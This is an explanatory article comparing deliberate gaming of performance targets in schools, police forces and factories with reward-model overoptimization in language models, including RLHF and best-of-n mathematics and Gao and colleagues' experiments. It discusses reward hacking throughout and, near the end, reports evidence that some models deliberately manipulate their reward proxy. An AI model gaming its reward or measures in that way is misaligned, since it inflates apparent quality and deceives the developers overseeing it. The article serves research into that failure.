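# Intentional gaming in organizations versus overoptimization of reward models

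## Background: performance targets, reward models and four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less trustworthy once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. Social scientists have since applied it to schools, police forces and factories, and machine learning researchers apply it to language models trained to earn a high score.

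In the 1990s, some teachers in Chicago's public schools changed wrong answers to right ones on their pupils' standardized tests, which raised scores without improving what the children knew. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a different case, in which researchers at OpenAI optimized language models to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scored highly. The reward model's score kept rising, but a separate score that the researchers treated as the true measure of quality rose for a while and then fell.

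Both cases have a goal, which is what somebody wants (children who have learned something, good answers), and a proxy, which is the measure that stands in for it. The regulator sets the proxy and rewards or selects on it. The agent is whoever or whatever is rewarded or selected. Optimization pressure is how strongly incentives, selection or training push toward better scores on the proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure weakens the relation between proxy and goal.

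### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's original remark was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets, trying to manage a chosen measure of the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation. Each country naturally picked the measure whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this. But in a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes".

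Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. The conference paper containing it, republished as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the British authorities' attempt to run a new monetary control system after 1971, an experience he called "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The usual explanation of the collapse, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from *Pears Cyclopaedia*, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks and their customers can switch to a substitute that isn't counted. The official figure then stays on target, while spending carries on much as before. Goodhart added that the authorities also want to show that they have met their target, so they may ignore manipulation by the banks even when they see it. Popular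 versions leave this out.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is much broader than Goodhart's, which described a statistical relationship that a policymaker had observed in past data and then tried to exploit.

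The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programs. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) asked how a government can find out whether its reforms work, and proposed two "pessimistic laws" about the numbers it would rely on. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt the indicator. Heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be tracking. Goodhart's sentence includes the first claim, that the indicator becomes less reliable, but not the second, that the work being monitored also gets worse.

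Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his better anecdotes concerns police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some officers failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the case. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, which distorted sentencing as well as inflating the clearance rate. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose fieldwork Campbell drew, believed that in many cases they had not committed those burglaries.

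### How a performance target works

When an organization sets a performance target, someone with authority chooses a measure, other people's work determines its value, and something those people care about depends on the result. For example, a Soviet nail factory would make its largest nails when planners set its production target by weight, and its smallest when they set the target by number of nails.

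The Texarkana "performance contracting" experiment in the United States is the simplest of Campbell's cases to follow, because the reward was cash. Private contractors used teaching machines to give extra lessons in schools to children who were behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued, correctly, that the agreed goal was improvement on that one test, but there was still a scandal. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the aim of the teaching.

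How much people tamper with a measure depends largely on the consequences attached to it. Campbell compared Chicago's voting returns, which had elaborate safeguards, with its census figures, which had few. People trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, but nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

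People working under a performance target know at least roughly what the measure is, because an incentive works only on people who know about it. They also often help produce the record. For example, police officers write down the complaints, and teachers collect the answer sheets.

### How developers optimize against a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not necessarily make it good at writing answers. To improve the answers, developers need a measure of quality, but nobody can write one down as a formula. The common solution is to learn the measure from human judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applies this approach to short summaries of Reddit posts, and its procedure is a good guide to the general method.

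The researchers first hired labelers to read a post with two summaries and pick the better one. The dataset held about 65,000 of these comparisons. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Next came the reward model. This is a language model with its output replaced by a single number, $r(x,y)$, the score of summary $y$ for post $x$. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

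$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have the same score, the labeler is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

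The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Developers optimize a proxy because doing so can improve a model a lot before it does any harm.

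Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model, without further training the language model. The developer samples $n$ answers to a question, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure.

Either method changes which answers come out, and researchers usually measure the size of the change by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}$ for the original model's distribution of answers and $\pi$ for the new one. Then

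$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an answer that has become about 2.7 times as likely contributes one nat.

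The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original model is exactly $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ if no two answers tie. To derive this, let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over the selected answers, for which $\log u$ averages $-1/n$. The divergence is thus about 1.4 nats for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest $n$ that Gao and colleagues tried. It does not depend on the quality of the reward model, because only the ranking matters.

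Reinforcement learning has no such formula, and developers often restrain it by building the distance into the reward. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty, giving

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. They gave two reasons. The penalty keeps the model's answers varied, and it stops the model from drifting to answers too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason presupposes that a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it learned from. KL divergence is a poor yardstick for comparing methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-$n$ does for a similar amount of optimization.

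Here the developers are the regulator, the language model is the agent and the reward model's score is the proxy. When an answer gets a low score, the developers discard it or train the model to be less likely to produce it.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

By the 2010s people were using Goodhart's name for several different failures. In the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated four of them, illustrated each with basketball, and added that there may be more. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave these categories more formal definitions and several subtypes.

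Regressional Goodhart means that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Height helps in basketball, but when "Goodhart Taxonomy" was posted, the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

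In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not produce the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. (Skill is the proxy in this example and height the goal.)

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's causes the relation between the measure and the goal to fail. For example, if teams choose players by height, aspiring professionals may lie about theirs.

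Garrabrant took the adversarial type to be the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark in *Embedded Agency* that it is the one people usually have in mind. It fits the standard examples from organizations, since a teacher who changes students' test answers and a sales manager who books next quarter's orders early both know they are improving only the number. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) also models deliberate gaming, by people who alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction from an algorithm. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, did not expect adversarial effects in their reward-model experiments, because they judged their models too weak to carry out such strategies. In their account, best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning select for the reward model's errors. Yet they open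 with Strathern's sentence and treat their results as an instance of Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant likewise group public policy and machine learning together. It is not obvious that a teacher who cheats and a search that happens upon a scoring error have enough in common for evidence about one to tell us much about the other.

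## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for error along with merit

A proxy can mislead a regulator even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose a regulator scores many options with a measure that is right on average but noisy, and picks the one with the highest score. That option is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, because errors in an option's favor make it more likely to be picked. Its true quality will therefore tend to be lower than its score.

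### The model with normal error

Manheim and Garrabrant describe this with a model in which the proxy is the goal plus random error:

$$M = G + X$$

Here $G$ is an option's value on the goal, $M$ is its proxy score and $X$ is the error. We assume that $X$ is independent of $G$, so good and bad options are equally likely to get a lucky score. We also assume that $G$ and $X$ are normal with mean zero and variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$.

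Now take an option with proxy score $m$. If its goal value is $g$, its error must be $m-g$. Because goal and error are independent, multiplying their densities shows how likely each $g$ is:

$$p(g \mid m) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{g^2}{2\sigma_G^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $g$, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $g/\sigma_G^2 = (m-g)/\sigma_X^2$, and solving for $g$ gives

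$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}\, m$$

The expected value of the goal rises linearly with the proxy, with a slope between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for reward models and proved that it still holds approximately when the error is small and bounded rather than normal.

For example, if the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An option that scores 2 then has an expected goal value of 1.6 and an expected error of 0.4. Suppose we draw 100 options and keep the one with the highest score. The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$, and the largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected proxy score is therefore about 2.80, and its expected goal value is 0.8 times that, or 2.24.

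| Options drawn | Expected proxy score of the winner | Expected goal value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

Under these assumptions, the gap between proxy and goal widens as the regulator selects harder, but the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues therefore could not attribute their whole result to this kind of error. The gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, so either the error broke the assumptions or some other Goodhart effect was at work.

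### Correcting the forecast

A regulator who knows the two variances can allow for the luck by multiplying every score by 0.8. This gives the Bayesian estimate of the goal, which combines the score with what the regulator already knew about how good options usually are. The forecast for the best of 100 is then 2.24, which is right on average.

The correction doesn't find a better option, though, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. With a perfect measure, the regulator would have found an option worth 2.51 on average, 0.27 more than with this one, and the correction recovers none of that difference. It also doesn't remove the uncertainty about any single option, whose goal value still varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Only more information about the options would help. Every inexact measure has this problem, and Manheim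 and Garrabrant write of regressional Goodhart that "it cannot be avoided".

Correcting for error can change the ranking when some options have noisier scores than others. Suppose option A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.1. If the goal has mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayesian estimates are 1.0 for A and about 1.36 for B, so B is the better choice.

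### When the error has heavy tails

The result that the goal only lags behind the score depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. As Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas illustrate in the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. Extreme errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a good option with a moderate error in its favor.

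A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal isn't, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary option with a very large error.

Suppose a goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a proxy equals the goal plus an error with a standard deviation of about 0.087. The error either is normal or follows a power law, in which case the probability that it exceeds $x$ is $(0.1/x)^3$ for any $x$ above 0.1. In both cases the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.96, so either proxy would look reliable to a regulator who checked it on ordinary options.

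Suppose the regulator keeps only options that score above some threshold $m$. With power-law error, an option with goal value $g$ passes with probability $(0.1/(m-g))^3$. Weighting each $g$ by this probability gives the average goal of the options that pass. For thresholds of 1.1 or more it has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] = \frac{\int_0^1 g\,(m-g)^{-3}\,dg}{\int_0^1 (m-g)^{-3}\,dg} = \frac{m}{2m-1}$$

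At $m=1.5$ the average goal is 0.75, and at $m=10$ it is 0.53. The table compares the two kinds of error when the regulator keeps the same share of options.

| Share of options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Top 1.2% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Top 0.18% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

With power-law error, the average goal value peaks at about 0.92 when the regulator keeps the top 8%, then falls back toward 0.5 as selection gets stricter, so very strong selection is hardly better than picking at random.

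El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this case and several others. They call the law weak when further optimization of the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. To tell which form applies, they examine how the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options changes as selection gets stricter.

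With a normal goal and normal error, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero, but very slowly. In the example with slope 0.8, it is 0.89 across all options, about 0.53 within the top 1%, and about 0.35 within the top millionth. With a bounded goal and an exponential error, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average goal levels off. This happens because an exponential error is memoryless, meaning that once it passes a threshold, the expected overshoot is the same however high the threshold is.

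A power-law error that exceeds a threshold tends to exceed it by more when the threshold is higher. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass, so if it passes, it tends to do so by a wider margin. The worst of the selected options therefore tend to have the highest scores. The correlation between score and merit among them turns negative, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law.

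They also considered a goal and an error that both follow power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter, and its correlation with the goal among the top options approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation can turn negative, but this may happen only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, it happens only when the regulator keeps about one option in four million, so ordinary testing would not reveal it.

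Even so, error that is independent of the goal can do only limited harm. A better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass can't be worse on average than options picked at random. A regulator who raises the threshold too far can lose gains already made, but the average value of the goal doesn't drop below its starting point.

### When the error depends on the goal

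This floor disappears if the error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Strong selection then favors the worst options, and the average value of the goal falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked at dependence in more detail and sorted the outcomes into four forms.

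| Form | What happens as selection on the proxy gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it |
| Benign | The goal rises to its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

The names don't quite match those in the earlier paper. The power-law example above, where the average goal rises and then returns to 0.5, is strong in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense because further selection does harm. Under the newer definitions, it is weak because the average goal never approaches its minimum of 0, and the normal case becomes benign.

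If the goal and the error are normal but correlated, the slope becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$, where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. In the running example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, independence gives 0.8. A covariance of 0.25 lowers the slope to about 0.71, because good options then tend to get inflated scores and the error makes up more of any high score. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the form of the law here, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, the slope can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ it is −0.25, so the goal falls on average as the proxy rises. Such a proxy was a bad choice from the start, and checking its correlation with the goal would have shown this.

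Their other example combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal falls to zero, which is the strong form. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The result therefore depends on both the weight of the tail and which options have the large errors.

### Do reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what heavy tails would mean for language models. They proved that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among options scoring above a threshold returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value instead grows without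 limit.

They also showed that a KL penalty, the usual restraint on reinforcement learning, does not protect against heavy tails. Suppose that the original model's scores follow a power law, with probability $x^{-3}$ of exceeding any $x$ above 1. Scores above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion answers. Suppose training makes them turn up once in a thousand answers and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 1.5, although the typical answer is no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because 99.9% of the answers are as before. With normal scores of the same standard deviation, the same rise would take at least 1.5 nats. If training favors even rarer and higher scores, it can produce the same rise with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

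Readers of the blog post objected to the word "catastrophic" because the worst outcome is only a return to the starting point. Kwa and Thomas replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine learning model loses an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that it would be bad for a developer if alignment training left its model no better aligned than before.

The evidence so far suggests that reward models don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used one to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal curve. Scores for strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best one they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from the original by more than 13 nats, and its average score would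 rise by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it.

True quality should keep rising when the error is light-tailed and independent, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error depends on the goal. In one of their examples, the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for options whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The proxy is perfectly accurate for the best options, but a very high score is far more likely to come from a middling option with a large error than from an excellent one with none. The average goal therefore never exceeds 1, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the middling options with goal values close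 to 1 need the smallest error to pass.) If every option had the larger error, the slope would be 0.2 and the average goal would rise without limit as selection became stricter.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A commenter on the blog post gave the example of a human judge who usually judges proposals well but then reads one full of clever manipulation. The judge's error on that proposal depends heavily on what kind of proposal it is.

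Maier, Maier and David's *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the tail results. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't characterize the error in their training objectives, that the conditions for a good outcome are narrow, and that the strong form is therefore the plausible default. They are right that a proxy's performance on ordinary options doesn't show where it will fail, as the example with a correlation of 0.96 shows. But not knowing the shape of the error is a reason for caution and more measurement, and doesn't make the worst shape likely. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in their tests, and the dependence they suspect is a better reason to worry.

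### Small schools at the top and the bottom

Selection for error also happens in organizations where nobody cheats. By spring 2002 nearly every American state was using test scores to hold its schools accountable. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) asked how much of a school's average score reflects the school itself.

Much of the variation in schools' average test scores is chance. The median American elementary school has only 69 pupils per grade, so a few talented or disruptive children can move the average. If individual scores have variance $\sigma^2$ within a school, the average over $n$ pupils has a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Average scores also differ much less between schools than individual scores do within a school, so for a school of median size, the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from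 about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools that size.

Small schools have the noisiest averages, so they should be overrepresented at both ends of any ranking. From 1997, North Carolina honored the 25 schools with the largest average gains each year. Kane and Staiger followed 840 elementary schools over four years of awards. Of the smallest tenth of schools, 27.7% made the "Top 25" at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Small schools' mean gains in math did not differ significantly from those of larger schools, but the variance of their gains was more than four times as large. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%.

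Kane and Staiger also checked whether a school's improvement lasted. If a school's score were a fixed level plus independent noise each year, a lucky year would raise that year's change and lower the next year's by the same amount, so the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5. If all changes were permanent, the correlation would be 0. For fourth-grade math scores in North Carolina, it was −0.37, which implies that about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

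Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act did not account for this noise and required schools to improve in reading and math every year or face sanctions. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina's pupils who were proficient in math rose from 55% to 70%. Yet over 98% of its schools would have failed the requirement at least once in those five years. Legislators rewrote it after an early analysis suggested that nearly every school in the country would miss it at least once in five years.

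Noise can also keep a school from winning an award. In California, a school had to meet its target both overall and for every sizeable ethnic or economic subgroup. Kane and Staiger compare this to making a school flip a coin for each subgroup and rewarding it only if every coin lands heads. Among small schools, the more diverse ones had slightly larger gains but were much less likely to win.

The Bayesian correction helps here because schools differ in how noisy their scores are, and more data helps too. Kane and Staiger (2001), in *Improving School Accountability Measures*, estimated that less than half of the variance in schools' reading gains between fourth and fifth grade came from lasting differences between schools. When they combined several years of each school's scores, giving past years more weight where a single year was less reliable, they could predict more than twice as much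 of the variation in future performance as with one year alone. A simple average of past years gave more than half of that improvement.

Averaging scores over several years reduces chance errors but not errors that repeat every year, so a lasting difference between schools is not necessarily a difference in teaching. Average scores are fairly stable from year to year partly because a school keeps serving the same kinds of families. Gains from one grade to the next are a fairer measure of what the school adds, but they are noisier.

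### A recovery that looked like a program effect

Selecting the lowest scores also selects for bad luck, which can make a policy look better than it is. Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900) gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. A natural way to evaluate the program is to compare the chosen schools' improvement with that of the other schools.

The model predicts an improvement even if the program does nothing. With goal variance 1 and error variance 0.25, the bottom 10% of schools have an average score of about −1.96 and an average true quality of about −1.57. If next year's error is independent of this year's, their average score will rise by about 0.39.

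Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, found that this happened in Chile, where conventional estimates overstated the effect of the P-900 program because they counted schools' natural recovery from a bad year as a result of the extra resources. To separate the two, they used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. These schools had almost the same score, so their expected recovery is almost the same too, but only those below the cutoff qualified for the resources. Any sudden difference at the cutoff is therefore the effect of the program. They concluded that P-900 did raise test scores, but by much less than people had believed.

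### Is this only regression to the mean?

One could object that this is all regression to the mean, which statisticians knew about long before 1975. Goodhart described a relationship that broke down when the authorities tried to use it, and the usual explanation is that banks and their customers reacted. In the normal model nobody reacts, and the slope is 0.8 both before and after the regulator selects. A regulator who expects 80% of the score is right on average, so expecting 100% is a mistake.

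This objection is right about the history, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept part of it. They note that nobody had formally laid out Goodhart's law or its relatives, so their own categories don't match the original discussions.

But selection does weaken the relation between proxy and goal, even in the normal model. The correlation is 0.89 across all options but only 0.53 within the top 1%, the options a selective regulator has to choose between. With heavy-tailed error the relation can vanish or reverse, which is much closer to the collapse Goodhart described, although here too nobody has changed their behavior in response to the proxy.

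Regressional error creates a gap between score and merit even when everyone is honest and nothing unusual happens, so anyone trying to show that something worse is going on has to allow for it first. A school's score may jump one year and drop back the next because a teacher altered the answers, or because the school had a lucky year. A jump and a drop are therefore weak evidence of cheating by themselves, and the economists who searched for cheating in Chicago also looked for suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers.

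## Extremal Goodhart: why true quality falls when a reward model is pushed too far

Thin-tailed random error that is unrelated to merit makes the goal lag behind the proxy, but it can't make the goal fall. When a goal rises and then falls, researchers usually suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches options unlike those used to check the proxy.

### Two ways to leave the familiar range

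Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of this effect. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified version of the true relationship, and the simplification does little damage until selection moves far from the ordinary cases. Suppose that an answer's quality depends on how much detail it contains, $s$, in this way:

$$G = s - 0.05s^2$$

A regulator who has seen only answers with $s$ between 0 and 2 fits a straight line to them and gets roughly $M = 0.9s + 0.03$. In that range, quality runs from 0 to 1.8, and the line is off by at most about 0.03. If the regulator then asks for more and more detail, quality rises until $s=10$, where it is 5 and the line predicts 9. At $s=20$, quality is back to 0, and the line predicts 18. Nothing in this example is random. The line ranks answers correctly up to $s=10$, five times the range the regulator looked at, so quality starts to fall only well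 outside that range.

In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different in the extreme region, so even a perfect description of the ordinary region fails there. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it can handle. Readings near the top of its scale then come with more damage than the usual relationship would suggest. More data from calm days wouldn't help, so the regulator needs data from storms. When the problem is just that the proxy is too simple, a better model of the existing data can sometimes fix it.

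These definitions concern the cause of a failure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) instead defines an effect as extremal if, past some threshold, more optimization makes the true objective worse. Every decline is extremal on that definition, so calling a decline extremal doesn't explain it. Heavy-tailed i.i.d. errors can also make the true objective rise and then fall, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which cause is responsible.

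### A reward model in place of people

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers must measure the true quality of answers at many levels of optimization pressure, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Instead of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true quality.

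A language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

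The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. Any error in a proxy came from its limited size or limited data.

Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall of the gold reward with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and a reward of 0 is the original model's average:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

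The first formula is for best-of-$n$ and the second is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward improves at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the improvement wears off.

For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

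and the gold reward returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Take the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold reward there is 1.25. At $n = 60{,}000$ it has slipped to 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion answers per question to lose the whole gain. Best-of-$n$ is slow to do damage because each extra nat requires almost three times as many answers.

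The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. As Gao and colleagues point out, the reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope at zero is infinite. They chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit the data, not by deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

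Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by lowering $\beta$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

The larger language model did not exploit the proxy reward any more than the smaller one. With 6 billion parameters, it gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes, and both models were weak by today's standards.

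Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at a given KL distance from the initial model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Reading Goodhart types into the coefficients

Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to two types of Goodhart effect. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent normal error, the gold reward would also grow in proportion to $d$, but more slowly. They therefore read the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the $\beta$ term, and so most of the decline.

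For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as before and the proxy reward is $1.3d$, the regressional part of the gap is $0.3d$ and the extremal part is $0.2d^2$.

| $n$ | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Regressional part of the gap | Extremal part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 60,000 | 4.11 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

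With little optimization, regressional error accounts for most of the shortfall, but by $n = 100$ the extremal part is larger.

Gao and colleagues think that causal Goodhart effects would look like regressional ones in their data, because part of the optimization is also wasted when a proxy rewards a mere correlate of quality, such as length. They ruled out adversarial effects for models as weak as theirs, but warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later evidence that some models do this.

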